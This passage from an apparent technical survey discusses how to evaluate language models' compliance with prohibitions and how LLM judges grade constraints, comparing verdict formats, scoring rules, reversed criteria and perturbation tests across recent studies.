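Positive wording did best on the three counting tasks and worst on JSON. The keyword result is the most relevant to content. Across all seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% to 59% when the wording changed from positive to "avoid". Many models presumably dropped the keyword because "avoid" appeared near it. However, Claude Haiku's results barely changed, and Claude Sonnet did slightly better with a negative wording.

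Negative instructions are often clumsily worded, and the clumsiness seems to cause much of the drop in compliance. On the word-count task, Zhan and colleagues also tried two longer positive sentences with nine of the models. Compliance fell from 54.9% to 48.2% with one and to 36.7% with the other, which put the number at the end. The "avoid" sentence scored 33.8%, only about three points below the second. In the eleven-model test, "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" scored nearly as well as the original positive wording.

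An instruction's wording can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the positive wording but fifth when the instruction was "Use no word count except N". Five human annotators mostly understood all the wordings as demands for exactly N words, so asking people whether the instruction was clear wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Coding agents show a similar pattern on much longer tasks. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the file of standing instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. The positive version told the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. The negative version told it never to add or change a function without the comment. Across 86 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions with the positive version and 17.3% with the negative one. For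 Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, the figures were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each version was a single sentence, so the results may depend on the exact phrasing.

These experiments turn something the model should do into a prohibition. An evaluator with a content ban would have to do the reverse, and most such bans have no exact positive equivalent. "Use only vegetables, grains, beans and dairy" keeps nuts out of the dinners, but it also excludes fish and eggs, so a model that obeys it has followed a stricter constraint than the ban.

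*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a task in which a model writes out reasoning for an answer it already has. The usual instruction tells the model not to reveal that answer. Replacing this ban with a plan for the structure of the reasoning made the text depend less on the known answer. However, the plan also gave the model extra guidance, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the change from negative to positive wording.

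A developer who wants a model to avoid something can reasonably try telling it what to do instead, and keep whichever version works better. But if an evaluator wants to know whether models obey the bans people actually write, rephrasing them as positive instructions would test something else. The evaluator learns more by testing several natural wordings of each ban and reporting the range of results.

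### What compliance costs the rest of the answer

A model can also obey a ban but give a much worse answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, then repeated each question with one of eight restrictions added. Some banned commas, colons or bullet points, and one banned the word "the". A judge compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one and rated how comprehensively each covered the topic, from 1 to 10.

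Prohibitions lowered seven models' average ratings by between 14% and 48%. The largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 35%, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 26%, so size alone didn't help. Banning commas cut the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 685 tokens to 297. On a question about vaccines, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 402 words normally and 55 when told not to use "the".

The models did better when they first wrote a draft without the ban and then rewrote it to obey the ban. Their answers kept much more of their length. In the table, the ratings, given by GPT-4o, cover all eight restrictions, but the lengths cover only the bans on commas and "the".

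| Model | Change in rated comprehensiveness | Length kept with the ban in the first prompt | Length kept after drafting and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17% | 52% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48% | 13% | 59% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models can write a full answer but plan a short one as soon as they read the ban. In support of this, they could predict much of the variation in answer length from a model's internal state before it wrote anything. In the rewriting test, some of the recovered length may come from the second prompt's request to keep the answer comprehensive, which the first prompt didn't include.

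Their comparison with base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, is more convincing. Under the same restrictions, ratings of the base models fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. The base models wrote worse answers even without restrictions, so their ratings had less room to fall. Still, the contrast suggests that models learn a few good ways of laying out an answer from instruction training, and do poorly when a ban rules those out.

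Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so ten people with graduate-level education in science and technology compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which was restricted. They rated the restricted answers 17%, 27% and 47% lower on comprehensiveness for the three models in the table, close to the judge's figures. They marked the answers down more for missing information than for poor readability or padding.

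The paper also reports that restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. This probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also make different claims. For example, when bullet points were prohibited, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than normal and the judges rated them about as highly, but they contained only 59% of the original claims.

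Bans on commas and "the" affect almost every sentence, and few users would ask for them. But a ban that companies do use, on openers such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!", cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113 and its comprehensiveness by 40%. Requirements can also make answers less comprehensive. An instruction to use hedging words such as "may" and "might", which is mostly a requirement rather than a ban, reduced comprehensiveness by about 26% for both Llama and Qwen.

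A ban on a topic would leave most sentences unchanged, so it may do much less harm, but these experiments didn't include one. In the Taboo study, the bans had little effect on how well other models could guess the word, but those models guessed poorly even without a ban, so the test could easily have missed a decline. All seven models in *One Token Away from Collapse* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

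### Why scoring answers one at a time hides the loss

Evaluators usually check quality by having a judge score each answer separately. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B, the restrictions appeared to lower quality by only 3.5%. When the same judge compared the answers side by side, the measured loss was 23.4%. For the ban on bullet points, the measured loss was zero with separate scoring and 13% with side-by-side comparison.

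A short answer can be accurate, clear and well written, so a judge that reads it alone gives it a good score. The missing examples and details are obvious when the judge also reads the answer written without the prohibition.

The two methods also used different criteria, which makes the gap look larger than it should. The separate score averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and a short answer can score as well as a long one on clarity. The side-by-side prompt had the judge rate comprehensiveness and usefulness, and told it to be discriminating and use the full scale. It also counted "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness, which penalizes an answer for obeying a ban on lists. A fair comparison would use the same criteria and scale for both methods.

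A compliance rate needs a quality score beside it, because a model can follow a prohibition and still write worse answers. Llama avoided commas in 99% of its answers when told to, but the rated comprehensiveness of its answers fell by 27%.

The control answers that measure unprompted compliance can also serve as the comparison for quality. The evaluator shows a judge the answers written with and without the ban, in random order, and asks only about things the ban shouldn't affect. For the dinner menu, the judge might check whether there are still seven dinners and whether each is a full meal for four. Losing a satay dish shouldn't count against the answer, because the family asked for no nuts. If the model drops Thursday's dinner, the quality score should fall even though the menu still satisfies the ban.

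## Asking a judge whether each constraint was met

An evaluator who uses a judge has to decide what the judge reads, which verdicts it may give, and how a program turns those verdicts into a score. Two evaluators who choose differently can report different compliance rates for the same answers.

### One grading call

In the earlier example, a user asks for a week of dinners for four, with a lentil dish and no mention of nuts. To check the ban on mentioning nuts, a program inserts the request, the menu and the constraint into a template and sends it to the judge. The template includes an instruction to consider only that constraint. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds prompts with many constraints, gives the example of a poem that lacks a required closing phrase. If the constraint being checked is that Li Bai wrote the poem, the missing phrase should not affect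 the verdict.

The template then lists the permitted verdicts. In Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source tool for grading with rubrics, the judge can answer MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS. It also has to explain itself in one or two sentences that cite the answer. If Thursday's trout comes with almonds, the output for the criterion "The answer does not mention nuts" might be:

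```
{"criterion_status": "UNMET",
 "explanation": "Thursday's trout is served with flaked almonds."}
```

The program takes the verdict from the first field of this JSON output and stores the explanation, which lets a person find the almonds in seconds. But the explanation doesn't show how the judge reached its verdict, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact. Because the judge writes the verdict before the explanation here, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict unless the judge reasoned beforehand.

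Sometimes the program can't read a judge's output. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, sent 129,770 requests to five judges, and only 27 outputs were still unreadable after a retry. They had fixed several problems first. In a pilot, 9 of Claude Opus 5.5's 90 outputs were incomplete because reasoning had used up the 64-token limit. A Google setting meant to force the right format had no effect on requests sent in bulk (0 of 20 test outputs conformed), but another setting worked every time.

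If the judge's output is unreadable, the program should ask again instead of recording a violation, because the output gives no evidence about the menu. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, a study of memory in AI agents, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran empty gradings with higher token limits until none were left.

### Yes or no, three labels or a scale

Guo and colleagues let the judge say only "Yes" or "No". It must say "No" if the answer contains even a small error or ambiguity, or lacks the information needed to check the constraint. Liu and colleagues use "applied", "violated" and "n/a", the last for answers on a topic where the constraint doesn't apply. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, has the judge score content constraints from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 if it follows all of them, a 4 if it deviates slightly, and a 3 if, for example,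 it ignores one but follows the others.

Two menus show how much this matters. Menu A has lentil soup on Monday and trout with flaked almonds on Thursday. Menu B has masoor dal on Tuesday and no nuts in any dish, but it ends with "All seven dinners are nut-free." Both include lentils, and both break the ban on mentioning nuts, though Menu B does so only in its last sentence. For the nut ban, the table shows the verdicts that the published rules seem to require, worked out by hand.

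| Format | Menu A (almonds) | Menu B ("nut-free") |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/No (Guo and colleagues) | No | No |
| Applied/violated/n/a (Liu and colleagues) | Violated | Probably applied |
| 1 to 5, lentils and nuts together (Park) | 3 | 3 or 4 |

Liu and colleagues wrote their rules for bans on doing something, such as using a risky programming function, so the rules would probably excuse Menu B. Under such a ban, explaining why the function was avoided makes for a good answer, and the rules' wording encourages it. An evaluator who reused the prompt for "do not mention nuts" would be testing a different constraint.

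Park's scale distinguishes the serious violation from the trivial one, at least if the judge gives Menu B a 4. But it covers required and prohibited content with one number, so a 3 doesn't show whether the lentils are missing or the almonds are present. An evaluator could score each constraint separately, or use a scale from 0 to 10. Finer scales suit constraints that an answer can partly meet, such as "focus on cheap ingredients". For "include a lentil dish", it's hard to see how a 6 would differ from a 7, even ignoring any effect of the numbers themselves. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no verdicts lose such degrees for qualities like helpfulness, but they accept this because they want to know how many constraints an answer satisfies at once.

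The formats also treat missing information differently. Suppose the constraint is "no dish may contain nuts" and Friday's entry is just "pasta with pesto". Pesto usually contains pine nuts, but not always. Under Guo and colleagues' rules, the judge answers "No" because the entry is ambiguous. Rao and Callison-Burch tell the judge to make a reasonable inference where it can and to save CANNOT_ASSESS for cases such as garbled text or a missing attachment, so their judge has to guess whether the pesto contains nuts.

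Two judges can apply different standards even when given the same detailed prompt. Liu and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5, regrade 500 stored answers using the same prompt. This changed 129 verdicts from "violated" to "applied" and only 20 the other way. On one set of answers that had to reproduce the steps of a procedure, the pass rate was 54.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and 79.8% with GPT-5.

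### When "yes" means a violation

An evaluator can check the ban by asking "Does the answer avoid nuts?" or "Does the answer mention nuts?" Menu A breaks the ban, so the correct replies are "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The program therefore needs to be told which reply counts as a pass for each question. If it counts every "yes" as a pass, the second question turns a compliance rate of 95% into 5%. An evaluator would notice that error with a single constraint, but could easily miss one reversed criterion among twenty.

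Rao and Callison-Burch label each criterion as positive or negative. For both kinds, the judge decides whether the thing described is present. A verdict of MET raises the score for "includes a lentil dish" and lowers it for "mentions nuts", because the program gives the second criterion a negative weight.

However, the two wordings aren't always exact opposites. In their printed prompt, Rao and Callison-Burch instruct the judge not to count a negative criterion as MET if the answer raises the problem only to warn against it. Menu B's closing remark would therefore probably be excused under the negative criterion "mentions nuts", but it should fail the positive criterion "does not mention nuts", where that exception wouldn't apply.

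Negated criteria can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Han and Kim found an example in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria. One criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a check before the main experiment, two of the judges passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asked questions and should fail, but it set the "criteria met" field to true, with the gloss "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". A program that reads only that field would record a false pass. The other judge, GPT-6 Luna, returned only a score, so its error may have had a different cause.

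This was one artificial test item, so it doesn't show how often judges make the mistake. But the evaluator can easily remove the ambiguity by using the labels "satisfied" and "violated", which refer to the constraint itself, or by asking the judge only whether nuts are present and having code convert the reply into a verdict.

### What happens when a judge overlooks a passage

When a judge overlooks something in a response, the model looks worse at including required content or better at avoiding prohibited content. For example, a model might be asked for a weekly menu with lentils and no nuts, and write one with lentil soup on Monday and almonds on Thursday. Overlooking the soup produces a false fail on the lentil requirement, and overlooking the almonds produces a false pass on the nut prohibition.

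Suppose a model is asked for 100 menus that include lentils and leave out nuts, and it meets each constraint in 90 of them. If the judge overlooks one relevant passage in ten, it finds lentils in 81 menus and reports 81% compliance. It finds nuts in nine of the ten menus that contain them and reports 91% compliance. The model then seems ten points better at obeying the prohibition, although it was equally good at both. The error is smaller for the prohibition only because few menus contained nuts that the judge could overlook.

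Judges probably overlook prohibited content more often than required content. A model asked for lentils is likely to put them in the name of a dish, where they are hard to miss, while a prohibited ingredient is more likely to appear as a garnish. The judge's explanation is also less useful for catching mistakes about a ban, because no quotation can show that a whole menu is free of nuts. Asking the judge to list every dish and its likely nut ingredients before giving a verdict might help, because a person could then check the list for gaps.

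This argument is theoretical. To test it, an evaluator could insert the same almond garnish into many menus and grade each menu twice, once against a rule requiring almonds and once against a rule prohibiting them. If the judge simply overlooks the garnish, the false fails on the requirement should match the false passes on the ban.

The test would also need both wordings of the question about the ban, because a judge might instead lean towards saying "yes". Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, saw such a lean when they had judges answer several yes/no questions in one call. The two faults produce different errors:

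| Fault | "Does it include lentils?" | "Does it avoid nuts?" | "Does it mention nuts?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks passages | False fails | False passes | False passes |
| Leans towards "yes" | False passes | False passes | False fails |

If rewording the question about nuts turns false passes into false fails, the judge tends to answer "yes". If the false passes remain, the judge is probably failing to notice the nuts.

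### From verdicts to a score

Once the program has the verdicts, it has to combine them. Suppose one answer satisfies both of its two constraints, and another, written for a longer request, satisfies three of six. There are three common ways to total them:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 5 of 8 constraints satisfied | 62.5% |
| Average per answer | (100% + 50%) / 2 | 75% |
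| All-or-nothing | 1 of 2 answers satisfies everything | 50% |

Pooling weights every constraint equally, so requests with long lists count for more, while averaging per answer weights every request equally. The all-or-nothing rate, the share of answers that meet every constraint, is closest to what a user with firm requirements experiences, but it falls quickly as the list grows. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 77% of answers with five constraints and 46% of answers with fifteen.

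Liu and colleagues pool their verdicts. When Guo and colleagues train a model, they reward it with the average of the verdicts on each answer, so that partial progress counts. When they test models, they report the share of answers that meet every constraint.

Verdicts of "n/a" complicate these totals. Liu and colleagues leave them out of the pass rate, which is sensible when a constraint doesn't apply but can remove a lot of data. One of their repeated runs had 20 scenarios with one rule each and a reported pass rate of 35.7%. With 20 scenarios or fewer, only 5 out of 14 gives that figure, so six scenarios had been excluded, presumably as "n/a". The rate would have been 25% if all six had counted as violations and 55% if all six had counted as satisfied. A pass rate should therefore be reported with the number of excluded verdicts. Autorubric also excludes CANNOT_ASSESS verdicts by default,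 but lets the evaluator count them as failures or give partial credit instead.

Some evaluators also give constraints different weights. In Autorubric each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for a fault, and a verdict $v_i$, which is 1 if the thing described is present and 0 if it isn't. If $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{W_+}$$

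with anything below 0 raised to 0. A rubric that lists only faults works differently, with a score that starts at 1 and falls with each fault found.

Suppose the dinner rubric gives 2 points for listing seven dinners and 3 for including lentils. The evaluator could add the ban on nuts either as a requirement worth 2 points ("does not mention nuts") or as a fault that deducts 2 points ("mentions nuts").

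| Answer | Ban as a requirement | Ban as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect menu | 7/7 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Menu A, with almonds | 5/7 = 71% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Blank reply | 2/7 = 29% | 0/5 = 0% |

With the penalty, a blank reply no longer earns credit for containing no nuts. The same violation also lowers the score more than before, although the number is still 2. If someone in the family has an allergy, the evaluator could set the penalty at 5, which brings Menu A down to zero. But the score can't go below zero, so a menu with almonds and no lentils would also get zero.

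Weighted scores are useful for ranking answers or training models. They aren't compliance rates, because a score of 60% could come from many combinations of satisfied and violated constraints.

### One call per criterion, worked examples and code

An evaluator checking six constraints can make six calls to the judge or ask all six questions in one. A single call is cheaper, but it gave much worse results in experiments with older judges. Huynh and colleagues used 250 answers to InFoBench instructions, for which three experts had answered the yes/no questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

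| Judge | One call per question | All questions in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.445 | 0.166 |

Both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when all the questions were in one call, and their answers were distributed more like the experts' when the questions were in separate calls. Separate calls also usually did better on student essays, which judges scored for qualities such as organization and word choice, but the difference was much smaller, and in a few cases the single call did better.

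When Park used Llama 3.3 70B as judge with a separate prompt for each type of constraint, the program could extract a usable score from 97.3% of evaluations. With all the types in one prompt, that fell to 52.7%. The single prompt also lacked the instructions tailored to each type, so the number of constraints wasn't the only difference. Newer judges may do better. Liu and colleagues put up to five constraints in one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but didn't compare this with separate calls. An evaluator who wants to save money can grade a sample both ways and see whether the single call produces more passes.

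Worked examples, which show the judge sample answers with the correct verdicts, have smaller and less consistent effects. Rao and Callison-Burch tested them on university chemistry answers that people had graded against 27 yes/no criteria. Five examples raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, correcting 54 wrong verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each setup ran only once, so these differences could be noise.

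Examples seem to help most when they illustrate the criterion the judge is about to apply. In Huynh and colleagues' essay experiment, the examples answered the same essay question. GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554 when the prompt included both examples and extra context. Huynh and colleagues added the two together, so their results don't show the effect of context alone. In the InFoBench experiment, the examples came from other instructions with other questions, and agreement barely changed (0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o, and 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama).

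Useful examples for the nut ban would include a menu that passes even though it contains nutmeg and one that fails because it contains satay sauce. Autorubric balances passing and failing examples so that they don't suggest one verdict is more common.

The examples also have to be right. In one of Park's, a text about solar power gets full marks for using the word "energy" exactly four times, but the word appears only three times. Code would have counted correctly, and Park does use it to count the length of an answer, asking the judge only whether the total is within the permitted range. Guo and colleagues check keywords, length and simple formats entirely with code, which covers about 5 of the 13 constraints in an average prompt.

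In their results on prompts with five constraints, GPT-4o satisfied all the judge-checked constraints in 89.5% of answers but all the code-checked ones in only 24.5%. Models may be worse at exact counts and phrases. But code allows no leeway, and a lenient judge would widen the gap, so we can't tell from these figures how much of it comes from the model under test.

Before their main experiment, Han and Kim looked for criteria that code could check instead of a judge. They had 75 criteria for summaries, medical advice and conversation, and four programs that could detect repetition, cut-off endings, formatting errors and overlap with a source text. A language model tried to match the criteria to the programs and found no matches. The four programs checked only surface features of a text, and a larger set might have matched a few criteria.

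Evaluators can also let the judge reason before it answers or take a majority of several verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did with IF-RewardBench.

### Clearer criteria and agreement with people

If five judges disagree about whether a menu meets a criterion, the criterion may be unclear, and rewriting it might help. Han and Kim tested whether this works without new human labels. They split each rubric into smaller criteria, had five judges apply them to a set of practice items, and found the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the disputed items and the judges' reasons and rewrote those criteria. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

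The clearest result came from SummEval, a collection of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The table shows agreement among the judges as Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. It shows agreement between the judges' average and the experts as Kendall's τ.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (α) | Agreement with experts (τ) |
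|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another but no more with the experts. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. Rewriting the other criteria, as a control, left agreement among the judges almost unchanged, so the choice of criteria mattered.

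On HealthBench and a set of everyday conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. HealthBench is the closest of the three to constraint checking, because each verdict is a yes or no on one criterion. But it was a weak test of the method, because the rewriting changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the graded items.

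Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model adopts one reading of an unclear criterion, which may not be the one people had in mind. For example, some judges would fail Menu B because it includes the words "nut-free", and others would pass it because no dish contains nuts. A rewriting model might change the criterion to "No dish may contain nuts", and all five judges would then pass the menu. They would all be wrong if the people who supplied the gold labels had taken "do not mention nuts" literally. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement among judges to find the unclear criteria, and the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what they mean.

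## Judges tested on altered answers and reversed criteria

An evaluator can get some gold labels without human graders by editing an answer with a known verdict so that the correct verdict changes. If Monday's lentil soup is the only lentil dish on a menu, replacing it with tomato soup means the menu no longer satisfies "include a lentil dish", so its gold label changes from pass to fail.

The same edit can affect a requirement and a ban differently:

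| Change to a menu that satisfies both | "Include a lentil dish" | "Do not mention nuts" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the only lentil dish with tomato soup | Now violated | Still satisfied |
| Add flaked almonds to Thursday's trout | Still satisfied | Now violated |
| Add a paragraph about kitchen knives | Still satisfied | Still satisfied |

The test also includes the cells where the verdict should not change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must change its verdict when something relevant changes and keep it otherwise, and reports that judges are far better at keeping a verdict than at changing it when they should. Stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is valid, since a judge that passes every menu is perfectly stable. The label-preserving paraphrases in MCJudgeBench test only stability.

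An edit can also change an answer without breaking the rule. One rule in *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on customer-service dialogues, allows an agent to offer at most three options. If an edit makes the agent offer exactly two, the agent behaves differently but still complies.

### Answers written to obey or to break a constraint

Canaverde and colleagues used a version of this design to choose the judge for SEQUOR. They paired 500 constraints with 500 everyday tasks. For each pair, they told Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 to each write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it, for 2,000 answers in total. Four candidate judges then read each answer with its constraint but without the task.

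| Judge | Compliant answers accepted | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

The judges missed very few violations but rejected about one compliant answer in ten. All four graded the same answers, so the six-point spread in the middle column comes from differences between the judges. Some of the apparent false fails may be due to writers' mistakes. An instruction like "Don't use any pronouns" is harder to follow throughout an answer than to break on purpose. If GPT-5.2 used a pronoun by mistake, the gold label would still be "satisfied", and the test would count a false fail against any judge that noticed the pronoun.

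Canaverde and colleagues inspected only a subset of the answers by hand, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it can be large in other settings. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing toolkit from the research organization RAND, used GPT-4o to edit 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each would violate a rule. A human reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with the edits.

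The detection rates in the table probably overstate how well the judges would catch real violations. An answer written to break a word limit can exceed it by hundreds of words, whereas most real violations are slips in answers meant to comply. SEQUOR's constraints also all concern form. Ignoring "write in capital letters" affects every line of an answer, but a prohibited ingredient may appear only once, such as an almond garnish in a week of dinners.

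Three of the four judges had also helped select the constraints. A constraint stayed in the pool only if those three agreed on at least 70% of sample answers, which removed constraints they had trouble judging. All three also had to judge that at least 70% of answers written without the constraint violated it. This second filter could favour constraints that these judges too readily mark as violated, and so inflate the false fails. The fourth judge, Qwen3-235B Thinking, took no part in the selection and scored about the same, so neither filter seems to have had a large effect on the scores, though this model is closely related to one of the three.

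### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from a single small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench. The first experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 valid pairs.

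The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of pairs, passed both answers in 21.7%, failed both in 22.7% and got both verdicts wrong in 17.8%. Random guessing would put about 25% of pairs in each group. Overall, the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so its verdicts depended on the answers, but only weakly.

The pairs with both verdicts backwards suggest that the judge wasn't responsible for every error. Mistral-7B may have written some answers that didn't follow its instructions. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs but accept that faulty answers or ambiguous criteria may have contributed. They also ran their models at a setting that makes outputs vary from run to run. Without a repeat run, we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed even with the same answers and criteria.

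The second experiment kept the answer fixed and changed the criterion. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations to require the opposite. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer and 32.2% when Llama had.

| Verdicts on the criterion and its reverse | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One satisfied, one violated (as expected) | 16.8% | 32.2% |
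| Both violated | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both satisfied | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the judge is insensitive to changes in the criterion. But in nearly all the failures, the judge returned "violated" both times, which could mean that it returns "violated" too readily, whatever the criterion.

It could also mean that many answers really did violate both versions. "Recommends a lentil dish" can be reversed in two ways. If the reversed criterion is "does not recommend a lentil dish", every menu satisfies one version or the other. If it is "recommends against lentils", a menu that never mentions lentils violates both, and a judge is right to fail it both times. HealthBench criteria often ask for a particular piece of advice, which small models such as Gemma 7B probably leave out a lot. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewriting reversed the meaning, but an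 answer can still violate both a criterion and its reversal. The 83.2% of Gemma cases without the expected change is therefore not an error rate.

### Whether the wording itself changes the verdict

In the same paper, Bagaria and colleagues make the broader claim that a criterion's wording partly predicts the judge's verdict. They trained a classifier on the criteria without the answers, and it predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two verdicts, so guessing gets 50%.) Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated.

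This could happen because the judge reacts to negative words or because it is usually right. Even without reading the menus, anyone could guess that more of them satisfy "includes a vegetable" than "gives the iron content of every dish". Training the same classifier on human verdicts would help separate the two explanations. If it predicted those verdicts just as well, the wording would be a sign of how hard a criterion is to meet.

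A cleaner test changes a criterion's wording but keeps its meaning. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 12 criteria for counselling dialogues, which Claude wrote in affirmative and negated versions with the same meaning. If a judge gives the two versions different verdicts, at least one is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without a gold label. Six inexpensive judges gave different verdicts in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean criteria. At least 6% of the verdicts with English criteria were therefore wrong.

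In one case the Korean criterion was, roughly, "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized but still returned "violated". Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that also reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the two English versions on short constructed dialogues. No person reviewed the criteria before the experiment, so some pairs may differ slightly in meaning, which would make the judges look less consistent than they are.

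Wording affected the verdict in about one pair in eight in this test, far fewer than the failures in the reversal experiment might suggest. Other judges also follow real changes in a rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) loosened a safety policy, and between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. At least 99% of those changes went in the right direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". Moving the policy's exceptions to a different place, which shouldn't affect verdicts, had a smaller effect of 6% to 9%.

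Reversed questions can also lead evaluators to score judges incorrectly. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how consistent judges are, scored every "yes" the same way even though one question was reversed, so it counted correct answers as contradictions. Every judge had nearly the same rate of contradictions, which suggested a fault in the test.

### Damaged answers with unchanged scores

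In other experiments, researchers damage an answer and check its total score on a rubric. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu altered answers to questions from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by turning statements into their opposites, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text.

Reversing statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score when the share of altered sentences goes from none to all, reversing a tenth of the sentences would lower the HealthBench score by about 0.04. Padding had a much smaller effect, and often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

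*RubricRobustness* treats judges' weak response to padding as a blind spot, since a reader would find a padded answer worse. But for a single content constraint, an unchanged verdict is often correct. A menu with lentil soup still includes a lentil dish after someone adds a paragraph about kitchen knives. Deleting text can break a requirement to include lentils or fix a violated ban on mentioning nuts, while adding text can fix the requirement or break the ban. Changing "the trout comes with almonds" to "the trout does not come with almonds" leaves the ban violated. An evaluator who damages answers at random has to work out the right verdict for each constraint, because a total score mixes verdicts that should change with verdicts that shouldn't.

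Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, made smaller and more serious changes. They inserted one medical error, such as a dose a hundred times too high, into an answer and used a program to check that nothing else had changed. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even so, both answers in a pair often got the same score.

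The cause was often a missing criterion. In a related test with detailed rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. A better judge can't make up for missing criteria. If the dinner rubric covers only lentils and nuts, even a perfect judge will give full marks to a menu that serves the chicken raw.

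### Why the numbers don't transfer to ordinary answers

The share of planted violations a judge catches depends heavily on who planted them and how. Yang and colleagues replaced some of a customer-service agent's rules with incompatible ones, and kept a changed rule only if a judge had missed the resulting violation. Across industries, GPT-4o caught 51% to 57% of the violations in the finished benchmark of 318 dialogues, GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%.

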